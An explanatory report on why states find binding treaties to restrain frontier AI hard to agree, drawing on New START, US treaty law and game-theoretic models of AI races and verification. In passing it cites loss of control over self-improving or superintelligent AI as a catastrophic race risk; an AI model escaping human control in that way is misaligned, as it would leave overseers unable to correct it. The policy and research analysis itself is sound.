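# Why governments find it hard to agree binding treaties to restrain AI development

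## What a binding AI treaty would require

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, told the UN Security Council that the world needs common safety standards (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). In the same week 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN member states to explore a new international institution for standards and verification. Neither the United States nor China signed, and President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control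 AI (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

### Binding and non-binding instruments

A binding treaty is an agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong against the other parties, even if no court can punish it. Declarations and voluntary pledges create no such obligations. The leaders' statement of September is a declaration, as are most international texts on AI. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, lists principles from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), UNESCO recommendations and summit declarations, and describes them as "vocabulary without obligation". The accord that American AI companies accepted at the White House in September is even further from a treaty, because its signatories were companies rather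 than states. Trump called their pledges "morally binding".

The same columnist thinks non-binding texts do some good. In 2015 a UN group of experts produced 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and two rival UN groups both reaffirmed them in 2021, four years after the original talks deadlocked. In the columnist's view, the norms gave governments a common language and a habit of consulting each other. But they took about a decade to write, and AI capabilities now shift within a few months.

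### The life of a treaty: New START

New START, an agreement between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, went through nearly every stage that a treaty can.

New START's negotiators first had to agree on what to count. They had a model in START I, a 1991 treaty that expired in December 2009, but much of New START's text still consists of counting rules. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each heavy bomber counts as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would find none to count, and the parties agreed on a number instead. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout, a defection fast enough to win a decisive lead before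 others can respond. A country with hundreds of spare launchers could have loaded them quickly.

The US and Russian presidents signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. Signing showed that both governments accepted the text, but it did not bind either country to the limits. That required ratification, the domestic step by which a state accepts a treaty its government has signed. In Washington, ratification took more than 20 hearings and a Senate vote of 71 to 26 in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). Both houses of the Russian parliament approved the treaty a month later. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, when the two foreign ministers exchanged the ratification documents, and each side then had seven years to meet the limits.

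The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) gave each side several ways to verify that the other was complying. Under Article X, each could watch the other with its own satellites and similar systems, and neither could interfere with the other's systems or conceal weapons from them. The parties also exchanged data on where their missiles were, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host kept under covers that hid their design. An AI treaty would need a similar way to protect secrets during inspections, because those inside a data centre are worth a great deal to a competitor.

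Enforcement, meaning the consequences imposed on a party that breaks or leaves an agreement, was much weaker. New START created no court and set no penalties. A party could raise a complaint in a joint commission, and after that its main remedy was to stop complying as well. This is roughly what happened. In early 2023 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections, Russia announced on 21 February that it was suspending its participation, and the United States responded by withholding its own data.

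New START was easy to leave on paper. Article XIV let either party withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and each party was the sole judge of that. Neither ever used the clause. The treaty had a ten-year term with one possible extension of up to five years, and the main political decisions were about whether to extend it. Barack Obama's administration signed it. Donald Trump's first administration was still reviewing an extension in 2019, and its officials declined to tell senators what they were finding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). Joe Biden's administration agreed to the full extension two weeks after taking office and two days before the deadline. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired.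 The second Trump administration did not respond, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

### Two American legal routes

Article II of the US Constitution lets the president make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree. New START needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and got 71. Any 34 senators can block a treaty, so a president whose party holds about half the Senate needs many votes from the other party.

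Most American international agreements are executive agreements, which a president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that an Article II treaty needs. Some rest on ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, as trade deals usually do, and others on the president's own constitutional powers. Under international law, an executive agreement that creates legal obligations binds the United States just as an Article II treaty does.

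In US law, the distinction matters when a new president wants to leave an agreement. If the agreement rests only on a president's authority, a later president can end it alone. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. If Congress has passed a law to carry out an agreement, the president may be able to leave the agreement, but the law stays in place until Congress repeals it.

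The Senate's two-thirds vote to approve a treaty does not stop a later president from withdrawing from it. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one, and presidents have made that decision themselves. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, as *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* notes. The Senate had approved both by huge margins, but neither president asked its permission to leave. When senators sued over Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without ruling on who was right. The two-thirds requirement may still favour agreements that both parties support. Treaty statistics are needed to show how long each legal form of agreement lasts in practice.

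An American president might not be able to make a binding AI agreement on executive authority alone. A 1961 statute bars the executive from committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authority from Congress. No one has yet had to decide whether a data centre counts as an armament. Private companies also own most of the machines that train frontier AI, unlike the missiles limited by New START, which belonged to the two governments. A government that promised to limit these machines would therefore need domestic law to make the companies comply.

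### What an AI treaty could limit

The crudest thing a treaty could limit is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor's blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. It argues that the next step in the race, in which AI systems improve AI systems, depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse cap would delay that step.

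A narrower treaty would apply to training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, for instance by capping the number of arithmetic operations in a single run. It could instead limit the pace of improvement directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out a plan that ends in coordination with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wants a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement, modelled on the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s. The columnist is unconvinced, because satellites can count the missiles those talks capped, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

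Capability thresholds would impose obligations once a model can do something dangerous, whatever its size. The September statement by heads of government mentions them as a trigger for states to meet. They are difficult to apply because somebody has to test the model, which means giving outsiders access to it before release.

Limits on how AI is used require little sacrifice from each side and do nothing to slow frontier development. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Security Council for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. In November, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*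 (2026). Longer delays before releasing finished models would not slow development either, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, because a company can keep building while it waits.

All these options are hard to apply to AI because the same technology has civilian and military uses. A nuclear warhead is only a weapon, so a country can give one up without losing any civilian benefit. A frontier model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair a bank's systems or break into a rival's, and both uses run on the same chips. Companies are also hard to separate from armed services. Anthropic sells its models to ordinary businesses, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites press accounts that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to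 work on offensive cyber operations. A limit strict enough to restrain military use would also restrain medical uses and economic growth.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that governments change. An AI treaty would ask each side to give up progress now in return for the other side's restraint over many years, longer than elected governments last. If China slowed down and the next American president withdrew on three months' notice, China would have lost ground that it might never recover. Foreseeing this, China would not sign. Even the present thaw between the two countries looks vulnerable. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who count "shifting political dynamics in Washington" among the things that could strain it.

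Another explanation is that AI capability is too valuable to give up while rivals keep building it. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump has said, and Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees the same belief in Washington and Beijing. In Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, he sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

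Governments may resist a binding AI treaty because they distrust each other or because they want to lead. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If distrust is the only obstacle, good verification would remove it, but verification cannot help if a government wants the lead itself. Trump told the UN that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, while the law scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. No treaty could satisfy both positions, however good the monitoring. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, disputes the premise. He told the Security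 Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but a product of choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

The remaining explanation is that smaller countries will not give up their chance to catch up. A cap on frontier AI would keep two countries at the top, while everyone else would face slower growth, more expensive models and foreign inspectors because of a danger they did not create. China presents AI as a development right, and Chinese developers release models whose weights anyone can download. These models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Indian Express columnist therefore advises India to accept oversight only in return for fair access to compute and models. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan did sign the September call for control, though it also includes a request that oversight not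 widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

### Three outcomes

These explanations answer different questions, and arguments about AI treaties often confuse these questions. States may sign no treaty, as with frontier AI so far. They may sign a weak one, such as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them from a distance, but allowed underground tests. Or they may sign a treaty with real limits and later withdraw, as the United States did from two missile treaties.

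Changes of government mainly help explain why countries abandon treaties. They explain why no treaty exists only if negotiators foresee the abandonment and find no way to live with it. Negotiators often do find a way, using short terms and withdrawal clauses, both of which New START had. The value of AI could keep governments from negotiating at all, or lead them to a treaty that leaves out whatever matters most. The hopes of smaller countries might well block a treaty among all UN members, but they cannot explain the lack of one between the United States and China, which could sign without anybody else.

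There are several kinds of evidence, and none covers all three outcomes. Formal models of races and of treaty-making show which assumptions lead to which result, but not whether governments fit the assumptions. Treaty records show how often states leave and whether a new leader makes leaving more likely, but they include only treaties that states chose to sign, so they provide little evidence about treaties that were never made. Surveys can measure how voters and officials say they would react to an agreement or a breach. Arms-control history includes cases in which rivals limited weapons they valued, but those weapons were not also central to the economy. Data on how AI capability spreads help to estimate how strongly states are tempted not to restrain development. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind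 if they could not follow the American lead, and infers that the United States could slow down somewhat without any treaty. The AI negotiations themselves are the most direct evidence of what governments will refuse, though governments seldom give their real reasons for refusing.

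## Game theory of the temptation to race

People who think AI is too valuable to give up while rivals keep building it often argue that "if we don't build it, they will". The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that this argument assumes the race is a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected than that both did.

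Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI or race. A country gets T (temptation) if it races while the other restrains, R (reward) if both restrain, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it restrains while the other races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with country A's payoff first.

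| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose governments A and B each choose whether to race or restrain AI development. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by restraining. A treaty that only records a promise to restrain doesn't change these payoffs, so both governments would still have the same reason to race after signing.

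### Repeated play and the decisive prize

Countries deal with each other more than once, so a country that races today can expect the other to race tomorrow. Suppose that each restrains until the other races, and then races for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A country that races gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ). Restraint holds if

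R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when T is 5, 0.78 when T is 10, and 0.96 when T is 50. A country tempted by a modest gain will therefore hold back even if it values the next round only half as much as this one, but a country that expects a decisive prize will do so only if it values the two rounds almost equally.

The weight δ depends on the agreement's chance of survival and the length of a round, as well as on patience. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the agreement will collapse before the next round for some unrelated reason, such as an election, δ cannot exceed 0.9, and restraint fails at T = 50 even for a perfectly patient country. A round is the time a country takes to notice that the other is racing and respond. A weight of 0.96 is demanding if a round lasts a year, but if countries can respond within three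 months, it amounts to only about 0.85 per year, so good monitoring makes restraint easier.

The formula assumes that the other country can still retaliate. If racing instead has a probability q of winning a permanent lead, which would let the defector collect T forever without being punished, the threshold becomes (T−R)/((T−P)(1−q)). At T = 5, a 50% chance of a permanent lead raises it from 0.5 to 1, which no country can meet. Whether a lead would last therefore matters at least as much as the size of the prize in any one round.

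Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI. Even a country that meets the threshold will restrain its AI development only if it expects the other to do the same, so two very patient countries will both race if each expects the other to.

### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1−e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

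Suppose n teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But if the team wins, which has probability 1/n, the cut also raises the chance of a disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so teams take more risks when there are more of them and when their enmity is greater.

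Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
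| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Information makes the outcome worse in every row of the table. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty with inspections, because each side would learn from inspections how close the other is. But the teams in this model play once and cannot make agreements, so they cannot use information to enforce one.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Two states compete, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. When m is low, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful. Risk rises when m is high, because even a tiny lead then decides the race.

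Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they find they are nearly level. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness can also set off a race, as it did when a close rival publicly demonstrated its ability by launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The researchers chose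 these single cases to fit their model, and they had to infer how decisive each race seemed from what people said at the time. Judged by what people say now, AI looks dangerous, since Trump and Bessent both speak of the AI race as if winning it would settle everything.

### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

Both models end after one race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models a race that continues round after round. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they do not build weapons. Two states do research without knowing how many discoveries separate them from "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings its discoverer a lasting benefit and imposes a lasting cost on the loser. Research by either state can also cause accidents that hurt both.

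The states can avoid the race with a bargain. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over one older discovery for every new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both start racing.

In one worked example, the bargain holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. When the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. When the gap is three or more, the leader keeps its discoveries to itself because the laggard no longer threatens it. The example sets the penalty for losing the race at 4 per round. When Stafford and Trager lowered it to 1, the bargain failed at every gap, because the leader had too little to fear from being overtaken.

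This conflicts with the simple repeated game, where a bigger prize always makes restraint harder. But the leader in Stafford and Trager's model offers a competitor concessions to stop racing instead of restraining itself, and it will offer more when losing would be worse for it.

A leader can often get a laggard to stop racing more reliably by sharing knowledge than by offering cash. If the leader pays cash, it keeps pulling ahead, and at some point it can stop paying without risk. The laggard foresees this and never agrees. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats. For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

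In such a bargain, the United States would share AI technology and China would concede the breakthrough. China would refuse if Salib is right that it will not accept permanent second place. It is also unclear whether the gap between the two countries is the right size, because ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months cannot be converted into a number of discoveries.

### When racing endangers the racer

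The main reply to the case for racing is that it gets the payoffs wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the racing view and revise it step by step. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Their four payoff tables reduce to this:

| Step in the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
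| The racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is very dangerous for both sides | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation reduces the dangers and brings its own benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

P falls because a race raises the risk of several catastrophes, including loss of control over AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by a country that fears losing. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

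The payoff from racing while others hold back (T) falls because domination might require a huge lead, and rivals can prevent one by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. If AI systems improved themselves quickly enough to create such a lead, they would also be harder to control, so the country that built them might not be the one that dominates.

The fall in P does not change the type of game. In the second row, each side still does better by racing whatever the other does, although the repeated-game threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The game changes when T is no longer larger than R, which requires that racing alone is also a poor choice. In the last row it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side wants to restrain if the other does and to race if the other races. The problem is then trust, because neither side would gain by cheating a partner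 that keeps its word. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same diagnosis from the assumptions of those who want to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and cooperation is the better strategy.

In the assurance game, the trust a country needs depends on how bad it would be to restrain alone. With the payoffs in the last row, a country should restrain if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too. If being the only one to restrain means subjugation, and S is set at −10 instead of 0, the country needs to be about 85% sure of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so neither figure is an estimate. The comparison does show that a government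 with nothing to gain by cheating can still race out of fear if it thinks losing would be terrible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They call this case unrealistic because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they argued that no AGI race was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and talent still moved between countries. The statements from Washington in 2026 make that harder to argue.

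Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad a catastrophe has to look before self-interested states stop. Two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where skill mostly decides the outcome. By their formulas:

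- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. This is the assurance game.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser still keeps 30% of the benefits, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a leader. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, it pauses whatever its rival does once the cost exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the cost reaches about 3.6.

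A government that takes a 15% risk of human extinction seriously would put the cost far above 8.9. If governments race anyway, they probably don't believe either that the risk is 15% or that the catastrophe would be that bad. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed. But Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*), so the perceived danger can evidently fall too.

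*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where two firms choose their speed at every moment rather than just once, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits. When that risk is low, the only stable outcome is for the firms to race, and when it is high, the only stable outcome is for them to pace themselves. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable.

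Fudenberg and Koh find that firms do better by all keeping to a safe pace than by racing only if the risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth that racing brings. If profits grew by 20% a year in a race and 10% a year at a safe pace, the risk would have to exceed roughly 10% a year. That is a demanding condition, but they count only lost profits. A government that also counted lost lives would slow down at a lower level of risk. They think their results might apply to the United States and China. They also find that a safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them.

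### Whether the race has a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to describing AI development as a race, because it has no equivalent of the Moon landing that ended the space race. Leads also erode because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model four months later, although OpenAI had said little about its methods. Rivals also copy models by training on their outputs, and Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this to its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

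If AI development has no finish line, restraint is easier than the decisive-prize argument implies. T, the payoff from racing while the rival restrains, is smaller because any lead is brief, and the rival can still retaliate. An open-ended competition also avoids the unraveling that would occur if both sides knew which round was last. Both would race in that round because no punishment could follow, which would remove the reason to restrain in the round before, and so on back to the start.

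However, leaks make one kind of agreement harder. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader offers the laggard knowledge, but the laggard has little reason to accept the deal if it can copy that knowledge anyway.

AI that improves itself is the strongest counterexample, because it could quickly widen a small lead. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, that chips and electricity would limit growth, and that rivals would soon start the same process. Much depends on how soon rivals start, because a six-month lead is minor if progress is steady but could be decisive if self-improving AI made years of progress in that time. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they argue against racing for it because nobody yet knows how to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same argument about the danger to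 the racer.

### Whether the benefits are too large to forgo

McBride and Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that the United States should accept no binding limits on its AI industry. They expect large gains in defence, medicine, science and productivity, and they think the country that controls AI will gain power over the others. They also argue that authoritarian states would cheat and use American restraint to catch up.

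The argument about benefits is more damaging to a treaty than the argument about cheating. If a country would give up so much under mutual restraint that it prefers mutual racing, its payoff from mutual restraint (R) is below its payoff from mutual racing (P), and the game is called deadlock. With T = 5, P = 3 and R = 1, the repeated-game threshold for δ is 2, but δ cannot exceed 1. In that case, the United States would not want the treaty even if it were certain that China would comply. If cheating is the only obstacle, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and monitoring and penalties could make a treaty work.

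Whether R is below P depends on what a treaty would restrict. A ban on most uses of AI would forgo the benefits that McBride and Thierer list. A cap on the most powerful new models would leave existing ones in use and only delay the benefits of better ones, so a country would weigh that delay against a smaller chance of catastrophe. McBride and Thierer see little to gain from the delay, because they regard fears about weapons of mass destruction as overblown. For a reader who shares that view, racing is rational in the ordinary sense.

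The country in the lead has more reason to refuse a treaty, because it expects to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using chips to enforce agreements, argues that even a country with an 80% chance of winning may gain by joining one. If an equal agreement is worth 1, losing and disaster are both worth 0, and racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, then that country does better by racing only if victory is worth more than about 1.6. Anyone who expects AI to bring dominance could easily value victory that highly, so the leader would join only if it thought the risk was much higher or the prize much smaller. The paper also suggests that the country behind could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

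### Experiments and exercises

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company one step forward and unsafe development one and a half. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan for the end. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental currency. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

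In the experiment's planned tests, players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict these choices. Further analysis suggested that players responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just done so.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The theoretical study *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are. In its model, a moderately hostile laggard holds back a risky technology until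 it has caught up.

The experiment also differs from an AI race between countries in ways that matter for treaties. Players earned 2 each per round if both chose unsafe development and 1 each if both chose safe development. Judged by the payoffs in each round, the game was a deadlock, and players gained little from mutual restraint except a lower personal risk of a setback. A reckless player could not cause a disaster for the other. Players also could not sign an agreement, and the researchers leave monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments.

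Policy exercises involve people with more relevant knowledge, but it is harder to draw general conclusions from them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the Day After AGI exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants receive a scenario that combines a national security crisis with a step towards transformative AI, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what it means for the United States. These exercises can reveal options that officials overlook and assumptions they share. They cannot show how often real governments would choose to race, because the organisers write the crisis and a few hours of discussion involve no voters, companies or actual losses.

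## Models and technical studies of detecting cheating

A country can safely restrain its AI development only if it would learn of a rival's cheating in time to respond. In repeated-game models, good monitoring therefore makes the threshold for cooperation easier to meet. But monitoring also lets rivals see inside a country's AI program, and a government may refuse that even if it wants the treaty.

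### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms, when matching each other weapon for weapon leaves them with the same balance of power and less money. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, cannot be the whole answer, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in.

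In one model, a state may arm in secret while its rival monitors it, and a deal holds only if the level of monitoring falls between a minimum and a maximum. The rival must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worth the risk, which takes more monitoring if the weapon is decisive or quick to build. But the rival must not learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build more arms itself, than to keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of monitoring works, and the rivals arm even though a deal would leave both better off.

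If there were no limit on monitoring, the rivals could always make a deal, even if cheating would quickly produce a decisive weapon. Under perfect monitoring, a state that starts to arm faces the same response as it would with no deal. It therefore gains nothing by signing and then cheating, and both sides save the cost of arming while the deal holds. In this model, a huge temptation to cheat is not enough to rule out an AI treaty. The treaty fails if the monitoring it needs would reveal too much.

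Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases: Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors, the arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for variety rather than at random, so the evidence shows that the problem recurs in very different settings but not how often it is the decisive one.

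The trade-off is worse when the restricted item is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods or close to other secrets. AI has most of these features. An inspector with enough access to confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might also be able to copy a permitted model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on any suitable chips, whereas a spy who steals a missile design still has to build the missile.

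Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to ease the problem. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state is complying, if both sides trust it not to leak. Better satellites and sensors could reduce the need for inspections. States could also restrict the civilian version of a technology along with the military one. In the 1930s, for example, a ban on all motor vehicles could have made limits on tanks easy to check. A cap on all new data centres would work similarly, because inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian computing.

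### How much time a country has to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a country has to react to cheating, and how that time changes during an agreement. In its model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them each month, so it slows as the follower catches up.

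A leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up in ln(1+u)/g months, where g is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its initial progress from research. Gan adopts the assumptions of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. These imply that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The six-month lag is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers.

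If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that secretly resumed research would therefore catch up faster the later it did so. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time the other country has left to detect the breach and resume its own work.

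Each country then decides whether to comply. In Gan's example, secretly advancing while the rival pauses (T) is worth 3.2, mutual restraint (R) 2.5, mutual racing (P) 1.0, and pausing while the rival advances (S) 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitors detect a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

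m ≥ ln[(T−P)/(R−P)] / w, which here is 0.383/w.

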